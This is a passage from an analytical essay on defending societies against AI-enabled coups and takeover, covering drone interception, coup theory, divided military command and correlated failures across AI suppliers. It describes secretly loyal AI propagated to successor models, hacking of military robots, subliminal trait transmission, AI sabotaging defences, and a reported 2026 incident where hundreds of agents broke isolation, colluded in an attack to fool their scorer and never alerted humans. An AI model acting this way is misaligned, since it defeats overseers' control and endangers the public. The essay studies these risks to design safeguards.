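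A slower interceptor can hit a faster drone by meeting it head-on, though the pilot has very little time to aim. Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap* lists head-on attacks among the responses being tested, along with cheaper guided missiles and networks of jammers. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* notes that fighter aircraft have done much of the intercepting. Interception of jet-powered drones improved in the autumn, but a member of Ukraine's parliamentary defence committee said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that the hard part was building fast interceptors cheaply in large numbers.

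### Saturation and reloading

Interception rates apply only while the defence still has ammunition. Suppose 1,000 drones attack a city with two independent layers of defence, each of which stops 90 per cent of the drones that reach it. The outer layer lets 100 through, and 10 of those get past the inner layer and hit the city.

If both layers run out of interceptors after the first 600 drones, six of those 600 get through, and so do the remaining 400, for a total of 406. Raising each layer's accuracy to 99 per cent would still leave 400 hits, whereas giving both layers enough interceptors for another 100 drones would cut the total to 307. If only the outer layer runs out, the inner one faces 460 drones instead of 100 and lets through 46, provided it has enough interceptors for all of them.

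The calculation also depends on the two layers failing independently. If 100 drones get past the outer layer because they fly too low for a radar that both layers share, the inner layer will miss them too, and all 100 will hit the city.

The Gulf states ran low on their best missiles. Roberts reports that they and their allies used over 1,000 Patriots in ten days, from regional stocks of perhaps 1,800 to 2,300. Lockheed Martin made 620 of the newest type in 2025 and plans to reach 2,000 a year over seven years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the United States has used between half and two-thirds of its combined stock of four kinds of interceptor since June 2025, and that replacing them will take at least five years. The office could not obtain the Pentagon's inventory figures, so these estimates are uncertain.

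Interceptor drones are much easier to replace. Ukraine's defence ministry reported deliveries of nearly 950 a day in December 2025, when Russia was launching about 165 drones a day. If a crew can try up to three times at each target, with a 60 per cent chance of stopping it each time, it stops 93.6 per cent of drones and uses an average of 1.56 interceptors on each. A raid of 1,000 drones would require about 1,560 interceptors, less than two days' deliveries, and about 64 drones would get through.

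At $2,100 each, those interceptors cost $3.3 million, against $35 million for the attacking drones. But the attacker chooses where to strike, and a Sting in one city cannot protect another 200 km away. If ten cities each need enough interceptors to meet the whole raid, the total cost is $33 million, nearly as much as the attacking drones. With good warning, neighbours could share mobile reserves and reduce the cost, but a country with hundreds of towns and power stations could not protect all of them this way.

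Attackers exploit gaps in a defender's coverage. RUSI's researchers found that Russia has too many scattered targets to defend and that Ukraine has become better at finding the undefended ones. In the Gulf, the share of Iran's weapons that hit their targets rose even after launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent. Roberts suggests a shift to softer targets as one possible explanation but cautions that nobody can yet separate its effect from that of American and Israeli strikes on Iran's launchers.

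### Very small drones and ground robots

Buterin gives the same brief reply about mosquito-sized killer drones as about mirror life, and describes a defence against neither. The wars in Ukraine and the Gulf provide little guidance on stopping such small drones, because a Shahed drone is larger than a motorcycle and its loud engine gives warning of its approach.

A drone that small would return a very weak radar echo and could enter through an open window. Shooting it down would also be too expensive. If the drone cost $10, a $2,000 interceptor would cost 200 times as much, about as bad a ratio as firing Patriot missiles at Shahed drones. Defences that work on many drones at once, such as fine mesh, sealed buildings and microwaves, make more sense. Some of these overlap with protection against disease, since a building that filters all its incoming air also has few openings for a small drone.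 Tiny drones carry little energy and struggle in wind, so a larger carrier would probably have to bring them close to their victims, and defenders could attack it.

Ground robots, unlike attack drones, can hold territory. A Shahed drone destroys itself on arrival, and a city can repair the damage between raids, but a ground robot can stay to guard a power station, search buildings and stop people from rebuilding. It moves more slowly than an aircraft and has to cross rivers, rubble and minefields, which gives defenders more chances to stop it. But if the unhacked France in Kokotajlo's example had spent everything on air defence, it could have excellent protection from drones and little to stop robots from taking its cities.

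No defence has yet faced weapons designed and directed by a superintelligence. Russia's switch to jet-powered drones suggests what might go wrong. Human engineers made a fairly ordinary change to an existing drone, and several months later Ukraine was still stopping the jets less often than the older model. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that AI will speed up science and weapons design while major defence programmes still take decades. They conclude that the existing American programme cannot preserve security on its own. An attacker that redesigned its drones every week might keep defenders permanently behind, as Ukraine was that summer, unless they had AI that could redesign interceptors at a similar pace.

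### What a city can field

A city could afford the cheaper layers of air defence, though not everything a national army has. Two thousand interceptor drones at $4,000 each cost $8 million, the price of two Patriot missiles, and would be enough for the 1,000-drone raid above. A city could also afford nets and computerized gun sights. Radars, maintenance and crews would add substantially to the cost. Sting pilots can now fly interceptors from hundreds of kilometres away, so several cities could share the best pilots, but each city would then depend on a communications link that an attacker could try to cut or hack. National governments would still have to stop ballistic missiles, and even Ukraine's lacks enough Patriots to do so reliably, as President Zelensky complained in UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026).

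The law restricts cities further. American federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and it generally forbids local police to jam radio signals. In December 2025, Congress relaxed these rules for state and local police with federal training, who may disable drones that pose a credible threat. This lets them stop a drone over a stadium, but it falls far short of letting a city run an air-defence force. Ukraine has gone further because of the war. A headline in UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air targets* (2025) reports an announcement that companies running critical infrastructure could join the national air defence system. Nets raise fewer legal problems because using them doesn't involve firing at aircraft or interfering with radio.

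The restrictions are reasonable because drones share the sky with airliners, ambulance helicopters and neighbouring cities' interceptors. Kuwait's mistake shows that even national militaries can fire on their allies in a crowded sky. If every city had its own guns and interceptors, the cities would need a shared record of which aircraft were friendly. Whoever controlled that record could influence what every city shot at, even if each city owned its weapons and gave its own orders to fire.

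## Who commands the defence: localized authority

Anyone who tries to seize a country by force needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to hold back crowds, and officials to carry out orders. Any of them can refuse or work slowly. Buterin's condition that localized authorities run physical security would keep some of this obstacle in place after machines have taken over much of the work.

### Why a coup needs people

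The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks that during a coup, each officer mainly tries to join whichever side he expects the other officers to join. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed told him that they wanted to end up on the winning side and felt responsible for their soldiers, and that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. Singh rejects two earlier views of coups. According to Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), earlier scholars tended to see a coup either as a battle won by the more competent side or as a violent election won by the side with more support.

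Singh uses a game theory model called the battle of the sexes, in which two people prefer different outings but would both rather go together than apart. As a made-up example, suppose an officer who prefers the government values being on the winning side at 12 if the government wins and 10 if the coup wins, and being on the losing side at 0. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability q, joining it is worth 10q and staying loyal is worth 12(1 − q), so he joins if q is above 12/22, or about 55 per cent. An officer who detests the plotters, and values being on the winning side at 30 if the government wins, still joins once q passes 75 per cent. The coup's actual chance of success depends on what all the officers believe about one another, so a side can win by bluffing convincingly that it will.

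This is why plotters rush to seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. It also helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed. Singh found that officers do not want to sacrifice their subordinates to a lost cause, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they called off the attack on parliament after Yeltsin's side persuaded them that their troops were deserting.

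Orbach thinks Singh underrates beliefs and civilians. When young Japanese officers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, the army's leaders seemed divided until the emperor ordered them to put the revolt down. After that, even sympathetic generals could not support the rebels. In 2016, Turkish plotters took over a major television station, as they should have under Singh's theory, but President Erdogan addressed the nation through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Whether soldiers act from conviction or calculation, the plotters in all these cases depended on many other people's decisions.

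On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand an end to martial law. According to the Constitutional Court's later ruling (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), he gave orders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough members had arrived to vote. He also telephoned the national police chief six times, and police blocked access to the grounds. Some members climbed over the walls, while others never got in. Citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances against soldiers who had landed by helicopter (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). The members inside voted unanimously to block martial law, and Yoon gave way within six hours.

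The court concluded that the vote was possible only because the public resisted and the soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. It did not say whether the soldiers and police held back out of conscience or because they expected Yoon to fail, so the case fits both Singh's theory and Orbach's criticism. Either way, a few hours of reluctance were enough for the vote to happen. In February 2026, judges sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his former defence minister to 30 years, and they called sending the military to the Assembly the core of the case (Dong-Ilbo, *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection*, 2026). Yoon has appealed. The next commander who receives such an order will also have to consider the risk of prison, which would not deter a robot.

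### How AI could remove the need for cooperation

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could take over a country without this cooperation. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It identifies three risk factors.

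AI systems could be openly loyal to a single leader, even if nobody had planned a coup. In one of Forethought's examples, a government facing a foreign rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders. In the officer's calculation above, q no longer matters, because a machine that obeys the leader whichever side is likely to win does not have to be bluffed.

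An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that made it. In 2025, hiding such a loyalty in a prominent AI system would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. But if AI systems replaced most of the company's researchers, its head could tell those systems to build the loyalty into their successors, which would then build it into theirs. A military might eventually buy some of these later systems. Its officers would give orders as usual and find out only during the coup that the systems were loyal to someone else.

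The last is exclusive access to powerful AI, which is dangerous even if the army still consists of human soldiers. A few executives or officials could use it to invent weapons and make them in automated factories. At present, anyone building a private army would need many workers over a long period, and somebody would raise the alarm. They could instead hack any robots the military had. Forethought points out that they might need only a fraction of the country's forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest from intervening.

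The table matches these routes to some of the safeguards that Forethought proposes.

| Route to a coup | Whose cooperation it avoids | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Robots obey one leader | Soldiers and junior officers | No individual controls enough military AI for a coup |
| Robots have a secret loyalty | The whole chain of command | Several independent AI developers supply the military |
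| Plotters hack the robots | The robots' legitimate commanders | Defenders get powerful hacking tools first and secure critical systems |
| Plotters secretly build an army | Engineers and factory workers | Several government bodies oversee weapons research |

A society could divide control of the robots in two ways. Junior officers could each command a small group, so that a general who wanted to use a large force would have to go through many people, as now. Or the robots could act as one large force but require several officials to approve their orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a veto for the courts. Using junior officers preserves more of what stopped Yoon, since each officer can stall. But it is slow, and defenders against fast drones may have only seconds to react. A sensible compromise might be to let machines shoot down incoming drones automatically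 but require any order to move into a city to go through human officers.

Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. It also wants robots to have a remote off-switch that works regardless of what their AI has learned. The switch would help against an AI with a secret loyalty, but if one office could switch off every robot, a plotter who captured that office could disarm the loyal units first. Giving each region its own switch would avoid this, though somebody would then have to reach all of them in an emergency.

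Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still think the safeguards are worthwhile, partly because many people who would take power if it were easy would not spend years clearing obstacles. That seems plausible for a politician or an executive, but it is much less reassuring about a misaligned AI like Consensus-1, which does spend years clearing them.

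### What local command changes

Suppose a city has its own defensive drones, which accept orders only from its elected officials and are kept by city staff in the city's own depot. A president who wants to use them must persuade the city, replace its officials or take the drones by force. An attacker seeking to control the whole country has to repeat this in every city, and the first attempts will warn the others.

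Existing police forces show part of the difference. South Korea has a national police force under one commissioner, so a few telephone calls could close off the Assembly. In Germany, the states run most of the police, and the officers on the streets of Berlin answer to the city's government. The United States has about 18,000 separate police agencies. A president who wanted all of them to help with a coup would have to win over thousands of mayors, sheriffs and police chiefs, any of whom could go to the press.

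But coups are usually decided in the capital, so if the ruler controls the police there, independent police elsewhere may not matter much. American law lets the president direct Washington's police for up to 30 days in an emergency, and Donald Trump did so in August 2025. Local command offers better protection against an attacker who needs to hold every region, as Consensus-1 does, than against one who needs to seize only a parliament building and a television station.

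Switzerland and Finland disperse their soldiers much more than their command. Each has a single national army, and Finland's police are also national, although Switzerland's cantons run their own. The Swiss army consists mostly of part-time soldiers, who may keep their rifles at home, although the army now stores the ammunition. Finland plans for a wartime force of about 280,000, nearly all of them reservists. This dispersal protects against a coup mainly because a ruler who wanted to use the whole army would have to call up huge numbers of ordinary citizens, and many might stay at home. If Finland replaced its reservists with robots in national depots, it might be just as hard to invade but would lose that protection. Keeping it would require giving regional bodies control of the depots and the robots' activation codes.

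Finally, a local force can refuse an order only if the national government cannot take it over at will. Local authorities can abuse this independence. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in paratroopers to protect the students. If Arkansas had owned an army of robots that rejected all federal orders, Eisenhower would have had to defeat it first. A country that wants local authorities to resist a coup therefore also has to decide how its national government can lawfully override a local tyrant. It could require a court or the legislature to approve each takeover of a local force, which would be slower than a presidential order but would still have allowed Eisenhower's in 1957.

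### Rival forces and civil war

Rulers who fear their own armies have often divided their forces by setting up a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia outside the army's chain of command and basing it near the capital. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied whether this works, using data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She compared coup attempts against rulers who had such counterweights with attempts against rulers who did not.

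She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where the army had armed rivals. Members of a rival force often have more to lose if the ruler falls, and plotters in the army find it harder to convince them that everybody has already changed sides. But rival forces did not reliably deter officers from trying. Creating a new one raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, presumably because regular officers resented losing money and influence. Since rulers tend to create these forces when they already feel threatened, the data may somewhat understate how well the forces deter coups.

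De Bruin also found that a force with a reason to resist can turn a short coup into a civil war. Sudan is a recent example, from after the period she studied. Its ruler Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as protection against the army. In 2019, the group joined the army in deposing him, and in 2023 the two went to war and drove more than 10 million people from their homes.

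A counterweight also protects whoever is in office, including a president who is trying to overthrow the constitution. Yoon used the presidential security service to resist arrest weeks after his impeachment, and the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against him partly for this (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). Buterin's localized authorities would not owe their jobs to the ruler, so De Bruin's evidence is only an approximate guide to how they would behave. They might be more willing than a presidential guard to resist a lawless president, and more willing to fight one another.

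AI could increase the risk of civil war. Human officers often surrender when they start losing because they do not want to get their soldiers killed or fire on their compatriots. If each region's robots keep fighting until ordered to stop, a coup attempt that would once have ended in a day could destroy several cities. But machines would not resent a rival unit's pay or prestige, which might remove one motive for attempting a coup.

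### Could local forces stand up to an army?

In the discussion of Buterin's essay hosted by Kokotajlo, Finnveden objected that American police forces together probably could not compete with an AI-run national military, even if each force ran its own AI systems. He is surely right about a straightforward battle. A city might afford a few thousand interceptor drones, but the national government would have aircraft, missiles and a far larger industrial base to replace its losses.

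Coups are seldom straightforward battles, however. The unarmed people at the doors of the Korean Assembly could not have defeated the soldiers either. They delayed the soldiers long enough for the members to vote, and the soldiers' own reluctance also helped defeat the coup. A weak police force could help in the same way if some people or units in the army were still undecided. If the whole army were machines obeying one commander, a delay of a few hours would achieve very little. Local police are therefore much more useful alongside a divided military than as a replacement for one.

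Finnveden suggested dividing the military itself among several AI suppliers, which he thought the government might want anyway. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces so that they would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's systems were misaligned, but he gave three reasons why it would not. Doing so would be expensive and would slow the country in its race against China. The government in the scenario decided in late 2027 that OpenBrain's AIs were trustworthy, and everything it has seen since has seemed to confirm this. Those AIs are also better than any human at politics, so they can influence the decision in their favour.

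His argument about cost is the weakest of the three. Armed forces have paid for rival suppliers before, even during an arms race. In 1984, during the Cold War, the US Air Force began splitting its orders for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney because it was unhappy depending on one manufacturer. AI might be a harder case, since two jet engines can be roughly equal, whereas a unit with the second-best AI system could be at a serious disadvantage. But a government might accept some disadvantage in exchange for reliability.

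Kokotajlo's other two reasons are much stronger for the race ending. A government that trusts its AI completely and takes its advice on procurement has no motive to pay for protection against it. Officials would therefore have to decide early to use several suppliers, while they still doubted the AI and could form their own opinions. Even then, using several suppliers helps only if their systems are not all loyal to the same side.

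### Whom the machines obey

Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, argues on his blog Astral Codex Ten that most ways of dividing command would fail. He thinks democracy survives because a would-be tyrant needs workers and soldiers, who believe in democratic rule. AI could replace both. Even if every citizen owned an equally good AI to earn a living with, the military would still have to take orders from someone. If it obeyed the president, the president could stage a coup at any time.

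Alexander argues that even if the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve every order, they could form an oligarchy. He considers requiring a majority of voters to approve each order with their own cryptographic keys, but doubts that anyone would implement this. He concludes that the AI soldiers must be aligned to democracy rather than to any person or group. He acknowledges that government would then ultimately depend on AI, but thinks it already depends on human soldiers in much the same way.

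Alexander's claim that a military must obey someone is true of any single army, but he does not discuss Buterin's option of having many forces that each obey someone different. A governor with one-fiftieth of the country's robots could not seize the whole country alone. Alexander could fairly answer that this replaces one potential dictator with 50 potential warlords, and the evidence on civil war partly supports him. A country could also allow only a few people to order an attack while letting many more, including judges and local officials, halt it.

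The claim about oligarchy is correct but incomplete. If an order needs approval from k of n key-holders, k conspirators can stage a coup. Raising k makes a coup harder, but it also makes a legitimate defence easier to paralyse, because any n − k + 1 holders can block an order. If there are three holders and all must agree, a coup needs three conspirators, but a single holder can stop the army from defending the country. If six of nine holders must approve, a coup needs six conspirators and blocking an order takes four holders.

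Shared keys could still make a coup much less likely. If each of three holders had a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would join would be 0.1 per cent. Singh's theory suggests that they would not decide independently, since each would consider what the others were going to do. If the first holder's agreement raised the second's chance of joining to 50 per cent, and both together raised the third's to 80 per cent, the chance of a coup would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4 per cent, which is 40 times as high.

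Much therefore depends on choosing key holders whose interests conflict. In Seoul, the defence minister's list of 14 people to track for possible arrest included the Speaker of the National Assembly. If the Speaker had held a key, President Yoon would have needed the consent of someone on that list. A general whom the president appoints and can dismiss would be a much poorer choice.

Keys would also be harder to ignore than written rules. South Korean law required the cabinet to deliberate before the president declared martial law. Yoon briefly told some of his ministers what he was doing, the prime minister and relevant ministers did not countersign the proclamation, and the troops moved anyway. Robots that needed valid signatures to start would have stayed in their barracks, but if they had received those signatures, they would have broken down the doors at once, whatever they found inside.

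Alexander's solution is meant for that last situation, when everyone with authority has approved something that a decent soldier would refuse, but it would take a great deal of judgement. The Constitutional Court needed 111 days to rule on Yoon's impeachment, while a soldier at the Assembly had to decide within minutes. Forethought sees no obvious answer to what an AI should do when different authorities disagree about the law, and warns that a leader could use other AIs to devise a justification that would persuade the robots. A narrow rule, such as never preventing the legislature from meeting, would have been sufficient in Seoul, and it would be easier to train and test than loyalty to democracy in general.

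Alexander's proposal has a more basic problem if the attacker is a misaligned AI, because it works only if developers can give AI soldiers the intended values and check that they have done so. In the race ending, OpenBrain wrongly believes it has done this. Human soldiers disagree among themselves, so a bad order may reach someone who refuses it, but if copies of one AI ran every robot, they would probably all make the same decision. Training AI soldiers to respect democracy would be a valuable addition to divided command, but relying on it alone seems reckless.

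### Dependence on one supplier

Whoever supplies an army's AI can also influence what the army does. Early in 2026, this led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. According to DL News, the war secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline for the company to grant broad access. He threatened that if it didn't, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for foreign adversaries, or recommend using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Buterin publicly urged Anthropic not to back down and called its position "very conservative and limited".

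Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, an opinion piece sympathetic to Anthropic's concerns, quotes both sides. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that autonomous weapons could not yet be relied on to show the judgement of professional troops, though he thought they might eventually prove critical to national defence. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained that the department had become "dependent on this one provider", which wanted to impose its policy preferences during an operation. The Pentagon applied the label and Anthropic sued. A federal judge sided with the company and called the Pentagon's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Court proceedings and private negotiations were continuing when Reason published the piece.

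Michael's concern is reasonable even if one agrees with Anthropic's two limits. If a company can stop an operation because it objects to mass surveillance, a company with worse motives might stop one for its own benefit. A supplier's refusal can restrain a government much as a soldier's can, but voters did not choose the supplier and cannot remove it.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's rival OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon that allows "all lawful purposes". As Reason describes it, the contract rules out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change that policy itself. Forethought had argued that terms of service would make a good safeguard because governments cannot change them unilaterally. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this, since the Pentagon could not make the company accept new terms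 and a judge protected it from punishment, but the Pentagon could still use another supplier with looser terms.

Using several suppliers, as Finnveden suggests, makes it harder for any one of them to betray the army, but it also makes each easier to replace if it refuses to take part in something illegal. The Pentagon's complaint about depending on a single provider suggests that governments will sometimes want more suppliers for their own reasons, contrary to what Kokotajlo expects, but they may prefer the most obedient ones. A law that set the same minimum restrictions for every military AI contract would prevent suppliers from competing by offering to drop them, although it would not stop a government prepared to break the law.

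Local authorities could become dependent in the same way. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin warns that governments "could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American company whose software lets armies, police and intelligence agencies combine and search large amounts of data. For example, 500 cities could each own their drones and give their own orders but use the same company's software to choose targets. If the company can update that software remotely, the company or anyone who controls it can disarm all 500 cities or change what their drones shoot at.

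Buterin would prefer a mix of locally developed technology and open-source technology, whose code anyone can inspect and modify. A city with its own copy could keep its defences running after a supplier withdrew, and could test each update before installing it. But few cities employ people who could find a hidden flaw in weapon-control software. Most would have to pay outside specialists or share a team with their neighbours, and make sure those reviewers did not depend on the company whose code they were checking.

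## Whether separate defences would fail together

A shared software supplier is only one thing that could disable the defences of 500 independent cities at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent systems fail for the same reason. In 2011, a tsunami left the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant with only one working emergency diesel generator. The plant had plenty of spares, but nearly all of them relied on pumps or electrical switchgear that the wave flooded.

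### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose a country divides its defences among n AI systems, and the attacker wins control only if all of them fail. Let c be the chance of a shared failure that affects every system, and q the remaining chance that each fails on its own. The chance of losing them all is

P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If five systems each have a 20 per cent chance of serving the attacker and fail independently, the chance that all five do so is 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. If half of each system's 20 per cent instead comes from a single cause that affects all five, that cause has a 10 per cent chance of occurring. When it doesn't occur, each system still has about an 11 per cent chance of serving the attacker. The chance that all five do so is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11⁵, or about 10 per cent. This is about 300 times as high as before, although each system is just as reliable.

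The table shows the chance that every system fails when each has a 20 per cent chance of failing overall.

| Number of systems | No shared cause | 1% shared cause | 10% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4.6% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 10% |
| 20 | practically zero | 1% | 10% |

Adding systems cannot bring P below c. A government that already has five systems would therefore gain more from finding out what they have in common than from buying fifteen more.

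The formula covers only the loss of every system, which is what Buterin's phrase "not all puppets" rules out. An attacker might need only three of the five. The chance that at least three fail is 5.8 per cent with no shared cause, and 11 per cent with a 10 per cent chance of a shared cause. Dividing the defences gives much less protection against this attacker even without a shared cause, so a shared cause removes less protection.

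### What separate authorities might share

The most obvious thing that separate defences could share is the AI model itself. If 500 cities use copies of two models, the number of independent defences is closer to 2 than to 500. Models with different names may also have a common ancestor. If that ancestor had a secret loyalty and each generation built it into the next, as Forethought describes, all the descendants would have it.

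Developers also train their models in similar ways on much of the same text. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Buterin's essay, thought that for this reason even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies might not provide enough variety.

Physical supplies are another weak point. One Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a handful of cloud companies rent out much of the computing power. Losing access to either could shut down a city's air defence system during a raid, which would be almost as bad as having the system turned against the city. A flaw in widely used software could have the same effect. Cities could protect themselves against some of this by keeping spare chips and running their own copies of essential models. Obtaining a model trained on different data would be much harder.

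### Evidence from shared mistakes

Nobody has measured c for military AI, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on the right answers. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

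Models agreed more when they came from the same developer, and also when both were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13. On the larger leaderboard, the same developer added about 7 points and higher accuracy about 5. A government that buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects. It may also be unaware of connections between suppliers. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

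Shared mistakes also make it less useful to have one AI check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the rest, it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. A city that used a second AI to inspect its weapon-control software could miss a flaw in the same way.

The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interview. In the formula above, this would correspond to a c of roughly 20 per cent. However, some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so it was not a mistake for every model to reject them.

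*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The paper cites earlier research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of similar size with correlation r, their average is as good as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to only about 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

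The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference, because an event that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise them all, and because the human figures come from other studies. Still, it suggests that people make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep some of them in the chain of command even where AI makes fewer mistakes on average.

These studies are much better evidence about errors than about loyalty. They suggest that AI systems from different suppliers might all mistake the same airliner for a drone, but they don't show that if one system tried to overthrow the government, the others would too.

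### Traits that pass between models

Research on "subliminal learning" bears more directly on the question of shared goals. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it produce thousands of lists of three-digit numbers. They discard anything that is not a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts to prefer cats too, although the lists never mention them. If a dangerous goal could spread this way, a supplier's model could pick it up from a rival's harmless-looking data.

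In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small part added to the original model. It faded if the added part was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained the whole model instead. They did not see it in Meta's Llama 3.1.

It also depended on the standing instructions that tell a model what it is. With one setting, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers removed the instructions. The rate before training was 9 per cent. Cloud and colleagues, who reported the phenomenon in 2025, did not observe it when teacher and student came from different base models.

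Accidental transmission by this route between rival suppliers therefore looks unlikely. Deliberate transmission is more worrying, because an attacker could look for conditions under which it works. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, the student mentioned wolves 98 per cent of the time when its instructions matched and about 1 per cent of the time when they didn't. A buyer who tested the model only with instructions that didn't match would have noticed nothing.

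### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research.

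Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and most joined the attack hoping to learn how to fool the program that scored them. They were not trying to seize power, but they often recognized that attacking another company was outside their instructions, and ethical doubts rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly took part.

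About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so they resembled 700 soldiers with the same upbringing and temperament. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did so. In human conspiracies of that size, someone usually talks. If each of the 700 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all would stay silent would have been less than 0.1 per cent. Either the chance for each agent was far below 1 per cent, or the agents' choices were not independent.

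Part of the silence has a more ordinary explanation. Some agents thought reporting was not their job, or saw no way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead. One OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, but the investigators did not examine whether this contributed to the silence.

The investigation itself had a common-cause problem. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that supplied most of the remaining 5 per cent of the agents. They did not catch it lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change.

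Independent researchers found signs of a separate case. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on public websites by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents pooled answers to a research task and shared ways around their restrictions. The findings are preliminary because the researchers could see the agents' posts but not their reasoning. Both cases involve a single company's agents, so they are much stronger evidence about the danger of giving every city the same model than about whether rival companies' models would cooperate.

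### Whether AI would neglect the defences that matter

Separate defences could also fail together if the same AIs designed them. Demski shared Kokotajlo's worry that these AIs would leave out or spoil the defences that could stop a takeover. Davidson had proposed comparing the AI's ideas with those of human experts. He added that people who caught an AI holding back could train it to stop, and might remove its misalignment in the process, so the AI would take a risk each time it left something out.

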